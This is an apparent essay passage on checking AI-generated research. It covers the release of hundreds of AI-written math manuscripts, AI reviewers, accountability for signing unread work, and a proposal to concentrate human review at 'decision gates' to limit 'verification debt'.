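A month later, mathematicians were still working through the proof when OpenAI released more than 700 further AI-written manuscripts. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, note that these were at different stages of verification and some were later revised or withdrawn. More attempts and better checkers can reduce the number of wrong manuscripts, but they can't settle whether mathematicians should want 700 at once, because that depends on what the work is for. More than two dozen Fields medalists had already signed a declaration that AI companies' push to use open problems as benchmarks harms mathematics.

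AI systems may still help judge what is important. In the study of scientific reviewing, experts rated the AI reviewers' correct criticisms as more significant than those of the best human reviewers. But people had already chosen the research questions in the papers under review. In the two trials of open-ended research, the agents chose which claims to pursue and settled for uninteresting ones.

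Someone also has to be accountable for the result. Scientific publishing assumes that authors have checked their own work before anyone else reads it, and Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that this first check is missing when one person produces more than they can read. Signing the work doesn't restore the check, because a person who signs without reading catches no errors. People may read more carefully if they will face the consequences of a mistake, but in many organizations those consequences fall on someone else, which gives the reviewer a reason to spend less time than the model of reviewing time recommends.

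Celik and Al-Hashimi propose concentrating human review at *decision gates*, the points where a result is about to support a further claim or an expensive decision. They use *verification debt* for the checking left undone when people build on an unchecked result. An idea that nobody has relied on yet creates no debt. At each gate, a named person either has the necessary claims checked or explicitly accepts the risk of not checking them.

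Reviewing only the results that lead to a further experiment could greatly reduce the cost of review. If agents produce 20 exploratory results and two lead to a further experiment, reviewing those two at $50 each costs $100 instead of $1,000. But the two will usually be the results that looked best, and errors can make a result look better than it is. Their error rate is therefore likely to be higher than the average for all 20, so finding few errors in an audit of typical results would not justify accepting these two without review.
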